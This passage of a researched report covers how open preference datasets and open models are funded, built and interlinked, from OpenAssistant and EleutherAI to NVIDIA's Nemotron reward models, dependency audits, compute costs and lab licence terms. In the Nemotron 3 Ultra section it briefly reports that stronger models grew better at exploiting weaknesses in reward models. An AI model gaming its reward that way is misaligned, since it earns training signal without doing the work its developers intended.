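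Two days later Lambert predicted that NVIDIA's funding for open models "will very likely dry up". He sees open models as one of Huang's personal bets, which managers trying to steady the company may not continue. Huang had also lobbied against US restrictions on Chinese open models, so the field also lost a political ally. Lambert's own nonprofit gives him a stake in the issue, but others share his concern. Slashdot's *Jensen Huang's Fall Hits 'Open' Models In Boost to Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) quotes the Financial Times, which listed four deals in doubt: investments in Thinking Machines and the chip company Groq, a partnership with Reflection AI, and the purchase of Hugging Face.

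The main counterargument is that NVIDIA's business hasn't changed. It still needs to know what future chips must do and still gains if many companies build AI instead of a few. Lambert himself accepts that the financial interest remains. NVIDIA can also afford the work, having told investors to expect sales to grow about 75% in its 2028 financial year.

Kress told analysts on 17 November that NVIDIA remained committed to open models, and she spoke of the Hugging Face purchase as going ahead, according to IT168's *英伟达最新表态* (2026). She also promised on the call to be "disciplined in how we commit capital", BNN Bloomberg's *‘Business as usual’* (2026) reported. That promise seems more likely to affect startup investments than Nemotron, which NVIDIA's own staff build and use to plan its chips.

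NVIDIA had announced no cut to its open-model programme by early December. On 1 December it introduced a new open model for quick decisions by agents, added cybersecurity companies to the Nemotron Coalition and scheduled Nemotron 4 Super for early 2027. This is only weak evidence against Lambert's forecast, because most of the work must have begun under Huang. A cut would probably appear first in the next budget or in projects that never start.

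HelpSteer costs little enough that NVIDIA could keep funding it on a much smaller budget, but it depends on a few researchers and on managers who will approve the release of data. NVIDIA could quietly stop paying for new human preferences and keep publishing weights, which serve its business most directly. Nemotron 4 Super will be an early test of whether NVIDIA keeps releasing more than weights, since the company published a reward model and training recipes with Nemotron 3 Ultra.

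## How university groups and volunteers find labour, grants and computing time

University groups and volunteers build open datasets and tools with students, unpaid contributors, donated chips and grants that last a few years. They can often start a project with these resources but seldom keep it running for long. They have neither NVIDIA's revenue nor a foundation like the one behind Ai2.

### OpenAssistant

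OpenAssistant is the best-known attempt to collect preference data from volunteers. It started in January 2023, weeks after ChatGPT came out, to build an open alternative. The Decoder named its founders as Andreas Köpf, Yannic Kilcher, Huu Nguyen and Christoph Schuhmann, and more than 20 developers and data and security experts worked with them. They recruited labellers through online communities and videos, including one titled "We Need Your Help!", which LAION, a German non-profit, still has on its project site.

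*OpenAssistant Conversations* (Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 13,500 volunteers completed over 625,000 tasks. The resulting dataset has 161,443 messages in 35 languages and 461,292 quality ratings. English and Spanish dominate, Spanish because well-known figures in the Spanish-speaking machine learning community promoted the project. If the average task took three minutes, the volunteers gave about 31,000 hours, which would have cost about $625,000 at $20 an hour.

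Volunteers built each conversation as a tree. One wrote a prompt, others wrote competing replies to it, and others continued from those replies. Because each step was a separate task, the project lost little when someone left halfway through. Writing prompts was especially popular, so a lottery decided which prompts went forward. Of the 66,497 trees, 52,159 consist of a single prompt that nobody answered, and only 10,968 are complete.

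Volunteers also ranked the replies to each message. The project combined conflicting rankings using a variant of Tideman's method, a voting rule that compares replies two at a time. The standard version accepts the most one-sided results first and skips any that would create a cycle, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A.

OpenAssistant's volunteers were unpaid, so the project used points and leaderboards to encourage careful work. Writing a reply earned more points than writing a prompt, but many of those points depended on other volunteers ranking the reply highly. A separate list for moderators, the "Trollboard", showed whose messages had drawn the most complaints and negative labels. Köpf and colleagues checked the results of moderation with Detoxify, a program that detects abusive language. Deleted messages had an average toxicity score of 4.6%, compared with 1.0% for those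 that stayed. This suggests that moderation removed some abuse, but toxicity scores are little help in judging whether the remaining answers were correct.

The volunteers were less varied than the number of languages suggests. In a survey, 89% of respondents said they were male, and the median age was 26. These figures are rough because only 270 people answered, all through the project's Discord server. A few enthusiasts also contributed much of the data, just as 28 crowdworkers had contributed much of the data for Anthropic's HH-RLHF.

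The dataset had a further weakness for training reward models, because OpenAssistant's volunteers ranked answers written by other volunteers, whereas InstructGPT's labellers had ranked answers from the model OpenAI was training. Reinforcement learning with the resulting reward model raised a 30-billion-parameter Llama model's rating on a chatbot test from 979 to 1,068, but lowered its score on a coding test from 0.20 to 0.15. Köpf and colleagues thought the source of the answers might explain part of the problem, and planned to collect rankings of their own model's output.

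Redmond AI donated computing time for training, and Hugging Face and Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, donated computing time to run the chatbot. Weights & Biases gave the team its software for managing experiments. LAION offered legal advice and acted as the website's official contact.

Kilcher announced the end of the project on 24 October 2023, less than ten months after it began. According to *OpenAssistant is Completed* (Willison, 2023), the team considered it a success because other developers had trained models on the data. But even with volunteers labelling for free, the team could no longer justify the effort of running the servers and organising moderators.

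The final version of the dataset, oasst2, is still on Hugging Face. In NVIDIA's 2024 comparison, OpenAssistant's data produced a better reward model than HH-RLHF but a worse one than HelpSteer2. People wrote nearly 153,000 of OpenAssistant's messages, whereas models write almost all the answers in newer preference datasets. The data is therefore still useful to researchers who want human conversation, or a training set that relies little on any company's model, though some volunteers may have pasted in automated text.

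No later volunteer project appears to have matched OpenAssistant as a source of preference data. Aya, organised by the non-profit arm of the model company Cohere, attracted more than 3,000 contributors and aimed to cover 101 languages, but it mainly collected text for languages that models handle badly. Members of SpeakLeash, a Polish foundation, built apps to gather preferences and gave over 60,000 responses to surveys about toxic language. Arena collects far more unpaid judgements than OpenAssistant did, but it is a company and publishes only a fraction of them.

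### EleutherAI and LAION

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded EleutherAI in July 2020 as a Discord server for people who wanted to reproduce OpenAI's GPT-3. Its members compiled the Pile, an 825-gigabyte collection of training text, and then trained a series of open models. They released GPT-NeoX-20B in early 2022, and it was for a time the largest open-source language model.

Success made the arrangement harder to sustain, as members found jobs elsewhere or started companies. Leahy and Black left to found Conjecture, an alignment company, and another member, Louis Castricato, started CarperAI, a preference-learning laboratory. The remaining leaders wrote in EleutherAI's second retrospective that most people could not keep doing advanced research on top of a forty-hour job. They set up a non-profit institute in early 2023, and said that more than 20 regular contributors were by then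 doing research full-time. EleutherAI now has 15 full- and part-time staff and about a dozen regular volunteers and outside collaborators, who still work mainly on the public Discord server.

One of EleutherAI's leaders told The NonProfit Times that becoming a non-profit let the group take money from companies. The Decoder's *EleutherAI went from Discord coders to a truly open AI research organization* listed the early funders as Stability AI, Hugging Face, the cloud companies CoreWeave and Lambda, the design company Canva, and Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub. Four of the five companies sold AI models, hosting or computing, so they had the same sort of commercial interest in open models as NVIDIA.

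Open Philanthropy has since recommended a grant of $2.64 million over four years for Nora Belrose to study interpretability at EleutherAI and hire others to help. Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a model. The grant doesn't cover repairs to the LM Evaluation Harness, although far more people use that program than read any one interpretability paper.

LAION also grew out of a Discord community. Schuhmann, a high school teacher, founded it with several others, including Jenia Jitsev and Mehdi Cherti of the Jülich Supercomputing Centre, a German public research facility, according to Helmholtz's *Artificial Intelligence for All!* (2023). LAION is best known for its enormous lists of captioned images from the web, which developers used to train image generators. Schuhmann said in Gulf News' *The future of AI relies on a high school teacher's free database* that the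 group did this with "maybe a budget of $10,000 from donors". The budget could be so small because web pages already contained the captions, but there is no comparable ready-made supply of preference rankings.

LAION is now a registered association with a core team of 21, and it asks the public for money, computing time or storage. Its ties to Jülich, where Jitsev leads a laboratory, may be worth more than the donations. LAION hosted OpenAssistant but has largely moved on from preference data, and it now seeks support for models in mathematics, physics, biology and video.

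The two groups have also shared a grant for supercomputer time. Stella Biderman, who runs EleutherAI, told a US Senate forum in *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem* that EleutherAI, LAION and the Canadian institute Mila held a grant to use Summit and Frontier, two of the US government's largest machines. She called it the only major grant for advancing AI on the government's largest supercomputer, and wanted Congress to fund more such grants.

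### Why people join open projects

Volunteers and university researchers usually get something in return for their work, even if it isn't money. Linåker and colleagues interviewed 17 developers from 14 open language-model projects about what they gained from the work. The researchers started with the 250 most-downloaded text models on Hugging Face that met their criteria. That list lacked community projects, so they added some they already knew about. Eleven of the 17 interviewees came from these additions. The sample is useful for identifying motives, but it can't show how common each one is. One of the four researchers also works at Hugging Face, whose SmolLM project is in the study.

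Many interviewees wanted to improve AI in their own language. Contributors to Aya who spoke neglected languages were especially keen because they had seen models fail in those languages. Members of Masakhane, a volunteer network for African languages, began making datasets partly because African universities couldn't afford existing ones. Others wanted training or a career. Masakhane teaches its contributors programming, experimental design and academic writing, and several have gone on to graduate degrees abroad. A developer at the Chinese company Ant Group guessed that half of China's open-source AI community are doctoral students who do little besides work and sleep.

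Publicly funded groups tend to see openness as an obligation. A developer of Teuken-7B, a German-led model for European languages, pointed out that taxpayers had paid for its 800,000 hours of chip time. Smaller organisations hoped to compete with large companies by pooling their work. A Thai company wanted recognition that it wouldn't get from a private model.

Linåker and colleagues found five ways of running these projects.

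| Who leads | Example | Who makes the main decisions |
|---|---|---|
| One company | Meta's Llama | The company |
| One research institute | Ai2's Olmo | The institute, with some influence from partners and donors |
| Several institutes | OpenGPT-X, which made Teuken-7B | Ten partners, under a grant agreement |
| Volunteers with a non-profit sponsor | EleutherAI | A core team, though volunteers lead some projects |
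| Volunteers with a company sponsor | BigScience, which Hugging Face coordinated | Working volunteers, with strong influence from the sponsor |

Even volunteer projects keep control of anything that many people depend on. EleutherAI lets members start and lead their own research, but its core team decides what goes into the LM Evaluation Harness because a change could invalidate earlier results for thousands of users. University projects can be slower. AI Singapore, part of the National University of Singapore, requires a contract for most outside contributions.

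Collaboration is rarest in post-training, the stage that uses preference data. Linåker and colleagues catalogued four ways for outsiders to take part in it, compared with 23 in pretraining and 17 after a model's release. Two of the four involve using shared tests and rankings. The others are trying out unfinished models for a developer and sharing specialised datasets.

Interviewees gave several reasons why post-training is hard to do with outside contributors. The methods require expertise, developers change their recipes too quickly to coordinate with outsiders, and no standard software exists for joint work. Companies also regard the details as a competitive advantage, but most universities don't, so secrecy can't be the whole explanation. A volunteer can add a recording in Yoruba to a collection without talking to anyone. A new batch of preference pairs, however, is most useful if it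 contains answers from the model in training, which may have changed by the time volunteers have judged them.

There is demand for shared post-training data, and when developers release it, others use it quickly. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence released Infinity Instruct, a set of instructions with example answers, and within three months outside developers had used it to tune more than 130 models.

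### Citations and upkeep

Creating a dataset helps an academic's career. An interviewee from Masakhane told Linåker and colleagues that open work gets more use and more citations, which researchers need for promotion. NeurIPS has a separate track for papers about datasets and benchmarks, where OpenAssistant published its paper.

Maintaining a dataset brings much less credit than publishing it, because correcting labels, removing private information and answering users' questions don't normally lead to a new paper. Developers in the study also complained that preparing data gets less attention and fewer resources than training models. The student who built the dataset may have graduated by the time users find a fault.

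Academics created UltraFeedback, but a company, Argilla, published the corrected version. HELM had Stanford's name and corporate sponsors, yet volunteers ended up maintaining it. These are individual cases, and nobody seems to have measured how long academic preference datasets receive repairs. But they fit the incentives, and so does the behaviour of Hugging Face users. Earlier research reviewed by Linåker and colleagues found that communities there gather around a new model and soon leave for the next one, so volunteers can't be relied on to take over the upkeep.

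### Computing time

Preference tuning itself needs surprisingly little computing. Suppose a university group tunes an 8-billion-parameter model by direct preference optimization on 270,000 pairs, about as many as Ai2 published for the smaller Tülu 3. Each answer, with its prompt, has 1,000 tokens. On top of the usual six operations per parameter for each token, the original model needs two more to provide the probabilities for comparison:

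8 × 8 billion × 540 million tokens ≈ 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations

One H100 running at 40% of its peak speed would finish the training in about 24 hours, which would cost $72 at $3 an hour. The larger Tülu 3 model has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 335,000 preference pairs. The same calculation for that model gives 261 hours and $782, which most research groups could afford.

Memory is a bigger obstacle than cost. A common training method stores about 16 bytes per parameter for the weights and several numbers that guide their adjustment. Keeping an unchanged copy of the model takes another two bytes per parameter. An 8-billion-parameter model therefore needs 144 gigabytes, or at least two H100s with 80 gigabytes each. A 70-billion-parameter model needs 1,260 gigabytes, or at least 16 H100s with fast connections between them, and in practice it needs more because intermediate results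 also take up memory. A department with a few separate machines can't train the larger model this way, even if it can afford the computing time.

Researchers can get around the limit by freezing the original weights and training a small set of extra ones. If they also compress the frozen weights to four bits each, a 70-billion-parameter model takes up about 35 gigabytes and fits on one H100. This makes many experiments possible, but the results may differ from those of full training, which the large laboratories' recipes usually describe.

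Reinforcement learning takes more computing time, because the model has to write new answers throughout training. Malik and colleagues used 768 chip-hours for each run with an 8-billion-parameter model. If the time grows in proportion to the model's size, a similar run at 70 billion parameters would take about 6,700 chip-hours. Results vary by chance, so a fair comparison of two preference datasets needs several runs. The table assumes three for each dataset.

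| Experiment | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| One run of direct preference optimization | $72 | $782 |
| One run of reinforcement learning | $2,300 | $20,200 |
| Two datasets compared, three reinforcement-learning runs each | $13,800 | $121,000 |

American researchers can apply for free computing from the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). The NSF launched it as a pilot in January 2024 with 14 other agencies, and 28 outside partners contribute computing and other help, according to *$195 Billion in One Month* by Granted AI, which runs a database of grants. Granted AI values a typical award at $30,000 to $500,000. At $3 an hour, that is 10,000 to 167,000 H100 hours. An award at the low end would cover the comparison in the table twice at 8 billion parameters, but only a single run at 70 billion. One at the high end would cover the 70-billion-parameter comparison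 four times.

NAIRR's supply of computing time is small for a country's researchers. It includes a million H100 hours from the cloud company Voltage Park, enough for 18 projects the size of RewardBench 2, which used 55,000 hours. Chemists, biologists and climate scientists also apply for NAIRR time. In 2026 the NSF invited bids to run a permanent operations centre, for which it planned to pay $35 million over five years, less than half of what it committed to OMAI.

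NAIRR's rules suit universities better than volunteers. According to Granted AI, applicants need an institutional email address, and graduate students need a letter from a faculty member. EleutherAI can apply as a non-profit, but a loose group like OpenAssistant would need an institution to apply on its behalf. Reviewers consider requests every month, and users must publish their results. A group can receive thousands of hours of chip time, but NAIRR gives no cash to pay for labels.

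European groups more often work through national supercomputing centres. BigScience, a project of over 1,000 volunteers, trained its BLOOM model on Jean Zay, a French public machine, at the invitation of the machine's operators. SpeakLeash trained its Polish models at the Cyfronet centre in Kraków. The centres benefit because a large training run tests their equipment. In Britain, Isambard-AI, a public machine in Bristol with more than 5,000 NVIDIA chips, opened fully in 2025. Biderman argued in 2023 that China and France stood out for the computing they gave their universities, and that American students could not do comparable work. By then, five academic institutions in France, China and the United Arab Emirates had trained language models with 20 billion parameters or more, but no American university had.

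Public computing has mostly helped with pretraining, where a group can plan one large run a year ahead. Preference tuning takes many small runs, each depending on the last. A researcher who sees that a reward model favours long answers wants to fix the labels and try again the same afternoon, so a few chips that are always available can be more useful than a large allocation with a waiting list.

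### Who funds alignment research

Several funders pay for alignment research outside companies. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, has made many of the largest grants. These are some of its awards.

| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI, a safety research non-profit | $28.7 million over three years | A larger research team |
| Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI | $22.7 million in October 2026 | General support |
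| EleutherAI | $2.64 million over four years | Interpretability |
| David Bau's group at Northeastern University | $1.1 million over two years | Interpretability |
| Atticus Geiger's research group | $737,000 over two years | Interpretability, open course materials and mentoring |
| Modulo Research | $408,000 over two years | Experiments on supervising models, datasets and capability tests |
| Epoch AI | $70,000 in March 2025 | Improvements to FrontierMath, a mathematics test |

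The figures for Epoch AI come from its own list of donors. Open Philanthropy (2024) announced the award to Bau, and Longterm Wiki (2026), a database that copies grant records, gives the sum for FAR.AI. FAR.AI's own announcement, *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), also names Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund as supporters. If the total of over $30 million includes the $28.7 million, one funder supplied most of it.

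FAR.AI also funds academics and independent researchers through its *Grantmaking* programme, which has $12 million from Open Philanthropy. The programme has considered only people nominated by experts, because it lacks the staff to assess proposals. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, takes open applications. Its *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)* offered $300,000 to $1 million for projects of one to three years on detecting and reducing deception by AI models. The UK AI Security Institute started its £15 million Alignment Project in July 2025 with partners from industry and philanthropy, and offered up to £1 million per project.

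Very little of this money is set aside for shared data. Of the grants in the table, only Modulo's explicitly includes dataset development, according to Longterm Wiki's *Modulo Research*, and it also covers two other kinds of work. Even if all $408,000 went on labels at $10 a pair, it would buy about 41,000 pairs, roughly as many as HelpSteer3 contains. FrontierMath is a shared benchmark, but Epoch AI keeps most of its questions private. The Modulo and FrontierMath grants together make up less than 1% of the money in the table.

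That percentage understates the support somewhat, because the table is only a selection and recipients of general support can spend it on datasets and software. Interpretability groups also release tools in the course of their work. But none of the stated purposes includes creating a reward model or preference dataset, or maintaining an existing one.

Funders may have good reasons not to give preference datasets more support. Better preference data makes chatbots more pleasant and useful, so a safety funder might expect companies to pay for it. Funders can also judge a named researcher more easily than a promise to fix labels for five years. The case for more support is that one well-maintained dataset can serve hundreds of alignment studies that would otherwise each need to buy labels or reuse old ones. Open Philanthropy and the NSF have already paid for extra annotation for PRISM, although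 its main grant came from Meta.

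## How open projects depend on the models of large laboratories

Open projects save most of the cost of labels and pretraining by reusing models that large laboratories have already trained. A group that can't pay labellers can use GPT-4 to judge answers, and one that can't pay for pretraining can start from Llama or Qwen. The project is then exposed if the laboratory withdraws the model, replaces it with a new version or changes its licence.

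### Five kinds of dependence

The harm depends first on where the model runs. Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can keep using that copy. A closed model such as GPT-4 runs on computers that its developer controls, so users lose access when the developer retires it.

A project's dependence on a model also varies with the model's role. Skywork's best reward model started from the weights of Llama 3.1 8B. Qwen3 32B generated answers for Olmo 3's preference pairs, and GPT-4 judged the answers in UltraFeedback. The reward model ArmoRM filtered data for SmolTalk, the instruction dataset used to train Hugging Face's SmolLM2. A project can also depend on earlier models indirectly, by reusing a dataset they helped to make.

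| What the project relies on | If the owner withdraws it | If the owner changes it | If the owner changes its licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | Saved copies still work, but newcomers can't repeat the training | The same recipe may give different results | Saved copies usually keep their old terms; new versions may not |
| Answer generator | Existing answers remain usable, but nobody can add matching ones | New answers differ in style and quality from old ones | New answers may be off limits as training data |
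| Judge | Nobody can recheck the labels, and training that needs live judgements stops | New labels and test scores no longer match earlier ones | New labels may be off limits for training |
| Filter | Nobody can apply the same standard to new data | Different examples pass | Newly filtered data may carry extra conditions |
| Inherited dataset | Projects that stored only a link lose the data | Old copies keep errors that the owner has corrected | Later versions may have stricter terms |

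Filters are easy to overlook because they add no text. If developers publish only the examples that passed, nobody can apply a different standard to the rejected ones.

Even a project that seems to publish everything can lose data it took from outside sources. Adhikesaven and colleagues found that NVIDIA's published reinforcement-learning data for Nemotron 3 Super has blank entries where material from two outside datasets belongs. A separate script downloads the missing text from its original source. If the owners took those datasets down, new users would get an incomplete set.

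### The June 2026 audit

Adhikesaven and colleagues first tried to trace such dependencies by hand, but they spent many hours on a single model without getting a reasonably complete list. They then built ModSleuth, a program that runs on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

ModSleuth gathers a model's official papers, model cards, dataset descriptions, code and announcements. It notes every model and dataset named in them, works out which names refer to the same thing, and records a link only when it can cite evidence. It repeats the process for each upstream model and dataset it finds. Another Claude model checks the links against the cited pages, and people settle conflicts the program can't resolve.

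The researchers applied it to four releases with unusually good documentation.

| Release | Developer | Verified links | Longest chain | Links to other organisations' work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Super | NVIDIA | 613 | 5 steps | 76% |
| Olmo 3 | Ai2 | 305 | 8 steps | 75% |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 98 | 3 steps | 76% |
| DR Tulu | Ai2 | 44 | 2 steps | 82% |

That makes 1,060 verified links, more than three times as many as GPT-5.5 Pro found from a single prompt. The percentages in the last column are based on a wider count of 1,654 links, which also includes connections ModSleuth found while tracing other models.

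Only 28 of those 1,654 links involve one model's weights passing into another. Another 350 involve work on training data, such as generating, filtering or rewriting it. A chart of which model started from which would therefore miss most of the influence.

A few model families dominate. Among one-step links that affect training, Qwen had 552, leading to 167 other models and datasets. Llama had 264, DeepSeek 162 and GPT-4 125, so Qwen had about as many as the other three together. This ranking depends partly on which releases were included, because Nemotron 3 Super alone accounts for 58% of the 1,060 verified links and NVIDIA uses Qwen heavily.

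Even the developers were unaware of some dependencies. DR Tulu's main paper names OpenAI models as the source of its training data, but an appendix also mentions data from ScholarQA, Ai2's tool for summarising research. ScholarQA's code uses Claude Sonnet 3.7 by default. This is good evidence that Claude wrote some of the data, though Ai2 may have used a different model.

About 24% of the links in the audit's database appear only in training code, so reading papers alone would have missed them. Olmo 3's paper, for example, describes the model's preference data in general terms, but file names in a training script show that some pairs came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o.

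The audit can't detect anything that developers left out of their public documents. A secretive developer therefore looks more independent than an open one, and Qwen3 appears to have few upstream models partly because Alibaba discloses little about its training. No complete list of links exists for comparison, so the share that the audit missed is unknown. Claude models both found and checked the links, so the checks may have missed the same kinds of errors. The count also gives a model that wrote half a dataset the same weight as one that filtered a small part of it. Ai2 made two of the four releases and helped to fund the audit, and two of the three researchers are affiliated with Ai2, although the audit reports unfavorable findings about its models.

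### The reward model behind Nemotron 3 Super

In one case from the audit, NVIDIA built a reward model from an Alibaba model to judge answers that no program could check. According to *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA started from Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507, a reasoning model with 235 billion parameters, and trained it on HelpSteer3, the commercially usable parts of Arena's 140,000-conversation dataset, and newer human preferences.

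NVIDIA used the resulting generative reward model throughout the main stage of reinforcement learning and again in a separate stage for human preferences. NVIDIA therefore trained Nemotron 3 Super partly on rewards from a modified Qwen model, although Nemotron 3 Super didn't start from Qwen's weights.

The chain of dependencies has many branches, because dozens of models generated the answers in HelpSteer3 and the Arena dataset. Adhikesaven and colleagues had to combine NVIDIA's paper, the reward model's card and the card for its preference data to reconstruct even the main branch. That branch can't be traced beyond Qwen3, because Alibaba hasn't published the model's training data.

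NVIDIA had some control over the reward model it built from Qwen. It retrained Qwen on preferences from thousands of people, and the finished model accepts written principles, which NVIDIA used to guide how Nemotron handles safety and questions about its identity. The reward model may still have some of Qwen's tendencies, especially on subjects that the human labels rarely covered.

The reward models for Nemotron 3 Nano and *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) also started from the same Alibaba model. NVIDIA lists Qwen3 32B as the base of a smaller reward model, *Qwen3-Nemotron-32B-GenRM-Principle*, and HelpSteer3 as its training data. A fault in how Qwen3 judges answers could therefore affect several NVIDIA models at once.

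For Ultra, its largest model, NVIDIA built a new reward model from an early version of Ultra itself instead of starting from Alibaba's Qwen. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that stronger models had become better at exploiting weaknesses in reward models, particularly smaller or less capable ones. The stated reason for the change was the quality of the reward model, not independence from Alibaba.

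Ultra still relies on other laboratories' models elsewhere. To train a specialist reasoning model, NVIDIA had DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, solve mathematics problems. The company kept the 545,431 solutions that gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, judged correct. NVIDIA later distilled the specialist's skills into Ultra. After further reinforcement learning, the specialist outscored DeepSeek-V4-Pro at its "high" setting on a test of olympiad problems, 92.5 to 88.0.

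Outsiders can't inspect every part of Ultra's reward model either. In its model card, NVIDIA (2026) lists a private third-party dataset for search tasks that involved Gemini 3 and GPT-5, but it also says it plans to publish the updated preference data used to train the reward model.

### Datasets made from other datasets

ModSleuth traces both models and data. *OpenDataArena* (2025), a project of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, looks more closely at how post-training datasets reuse each other's data. Its software reads a dataset's description, then the linked papers, code and blog posts, and identifies the sources that the developers actually used. It discards weakly supported links and sends doubtful ones to human experts.

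The researchers started with 70 of the best-performing datasets in mathematics, code, science and general conversation. They traced these back to a network of 411 datasets with 941 links. The fields share most of their sources. Ten science datasets alone led back to 331 of the 411, about 81%. A few very large collections probably explain much of this overlap, since a dataset that includes one of them also inherits all of its sources.

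Mathematics had the longest chains, with a maximum depth of 11, because developers repeatedly rewrite old problems or have stronger models solve them again. Hendrycks MATH, a well-known collection of competition problems, appeared as a source 16 times. A project can therefore combine several datasets that look different and end up with many copies of the same questions.

Test questions can spread in the same way. The training set Big-Math-RL-Verified includes material from the Omni-MATH test, and DeepCoder-Preview includes a version of the coding test LiveCodeBench. Other developers then build on contaminated datasets because they appear good. Someone who checks only the newest dataset's description may never learn that it contains test material.

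Adhikesaven and colleagues found that even one company may handle this problem inconsistently. NVIDIA used data derived from SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering test, to train Nemotron 3 Super, then reported the model's score on that test. For Nemotron-Cascade, it removed training examples from every software project that appears in the test. The stricter method leaves less training data but gives a more trustworthy score.

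OpenDataArena chose instruction-tuning datasets, mostly popular ones, so its figures don't describe preference datasets as a whole. But the same thing can happen with preference pairs, as it did with Skywork's SynPref-40M and the training data for INF-ORM.

### Whose models people download

Download figures show more broadly, but less precisely, who supplies open models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) examined 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models from Hugging Face between June 2020 and August 2025. It counted at most one download per user per day, and most of its comparisons excluded models more than a year old because automated systems keep downloading old models that hardly anyone uses.

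Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together accounted for 40% to 60% of model downloads. Their share then fell as hobbyists and online communities released their own models, many of them for making images. In the year to August 2025, Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads of new models and American developers for 15.8%. DeepSeek and Qwen together had about 14%.

These national shares probably understate the use of models from large developers, because the ranking counts compressed or repackaged models under the groups that modified them rather than the companies that trained them. Such groups had more than 22% of recent downloads. The figures also cover image, speech and search models. Text generation made up only about a fifth of downloads in 2025, so the figures are weak evidence of which models developers use as judges or answer generators. The audit is better evidence,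 though it covers only four releases.

Longpre and colleagues also found that models with published training data fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to about 39% in 2025. Part of the fall comes from a change in what people download. In 2022, small models that classify or search text dominated, and their developers commonly trained them on public data. Whatever the cause, a project that builds on today's popular models will usually be unable to check what data they were trained on.

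### What the laboratories' terms forbid

With some exceptions, OpenAI's Services Agreement forbids customers from using output "to develop artificial intelligence models that compete with OpenAI's products and services". OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, still refer to that agreement as a governing contract.

An older text, OpenAI's *Business Terms*, included an exception that let customers use output to train models that mainly classify or organise data, as long as they didn't distribute those models. A private reward model might qualify because it sorts answers by quality, but a published one would not.

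According to the copy on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, Anthropic's Commercial Terms forbid customers from using its services to train competing models without approval. They also forbid customers from supporting anyone else's attempt to do so. Anthropic's *K12 Terms* apply the same restriction on competing models to schools.

Anthropic's *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* allows customers to train models on Claude's answers only if those models don't compete with Anthropic's. It gives safety and commercial reasons for this restriction. Models trained on Claude's answers may lack its safeguards, and Anthropic can't monitor how people use them. Anthropic also doesn't want customers to use its investment to build direct competitors. A small classifier for sorting documents seems to be allowed, but it's less clear whether a university could release a free general-purpose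 assistant.

These terms are contracts, so they mainly bind the customer who generated the answers. Someone who only downloads the finished dataset has not agreed to them. The laboratories also give up most claims to the text. OpenAI assigns its rights in output to the customer, according to the August 2026 version in ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*. Anthropic does the same, but only if the customer complies with its terms, according to another ConductAtlas record.

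Many people who download datasets are also OpenAI customers and so are bound by its terms. But OpenAI's older terms said that answers generated for other users don't count as a customer's own output. Under that wording, the ban would not seem to cover GPT-4 labels that a researcher found in someone else's dataset.

The publisher of the dataset takes a greater risk. Anyone who releases Claude's judgements as training data for general assistants could be accused of supporting a competitor. The laboratory's simplest response is to close the publisher's account, which would hurt a group that needs the same models for its experiments. OpenAI's older terms capped most damages at what the customer had paid in the previous twelve months. The cap did not apply to wilful misconduct, so a customer who knowingly broke the rule might lose that protection.

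A dataset's own licence can add conditions for everyone who uses it. Companies also risk more than individual researchers do. NVIDIA, for example, replaced ChatGPT's replies in HelpSteer2 and used only some of Arena's data, even though it might have had a good legal defence for using more.

### Conditions in open-weight licences

An open-weight licence applies to anyone who uses the weights, including people who have never had an account with the developer. Meta's licence for Llama 3 barred the use of the model or its output "to improve any other large language model", except other Llama 3 models. From Llama 3.1, Meta allowed this use but required developers who distributed the improved model to put "Llama" at the start of its name and display the words "Built with Llama".

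Both conditions affect reward models. NVIDIA's 49-billion-parameter reward model has "Llama" in its name and, according to its model card, is covered by Meta's licence as well as NVIDIA's own. It is less clear which conditions apply when a developer uses such a reward model to train another model. If the reward model's scores count as Llama output, the new model might need "Llama" in its name too.

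Licence terms are even harder to apply to longer chains of models and datasets. Llama 3 70B rated web pages for their educational value. Hugging Face trained a small classifier on the ratings, used it to select pages for FineMath, a mathematics dataset, and then used FineMath to train SmolLM3. Adhikesaven and colleagues leave open whether this counts as using Llama's output to improve another language model. FineMath consists of web pages and contains no text by Llama, and a researcher who downloads it may never have accepted Meta's licence. A claim against the researcher therefore looks weak, but a cautious company might still avoid the data.

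When developing Olmo 3, Ai2 avoided the question where it could. It wanted to use NVIDIA's Llama-Nemotron post-training dataset, which contains answers from several models. Of the dataset's reasoning examples, Ai2 kept only those generated by DeepSeek and Qwen models without any use of Llama. It could select these because NVIDIA had recorded where the examples came from. Without such records, Ai2 would have had to drop the whole dataset or accept the risk.

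Ai2 also rebuilt some datasets. SwallowMath contains mathematics texts rewritten with Llama, so Ai2 repeated the method with Qwen3 and called the result CraneMath. It made a similar change for code with a Qwen2.5 model. These replacements gave Olmo 3 cleaner legal terms but increased its dependence on Alibaba.

Alibaba released the Qwen3 weights under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that permits commercial use and can't be revoked for users who follow its terms. Alibaba could choose stricter terms for a future Qwen model, but that wouldn't change the rights people already have to Qwen3. Users have less certainty about their rights to many other models. In Longpre and colleagues' data for 2025, 31% of downloads were of models with no documented licence.

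### Retired models and missing base models

When a company retires a closed model, datasets made with it remain usable, but nobody can repeat the work. A developer could use a current judge model to relabel all six pairs of answers for each of UltraFeedback's roughly 64,000 prompts. At the earlier estimate of $90 per 10,000 pairs, this would cost about $3,500.

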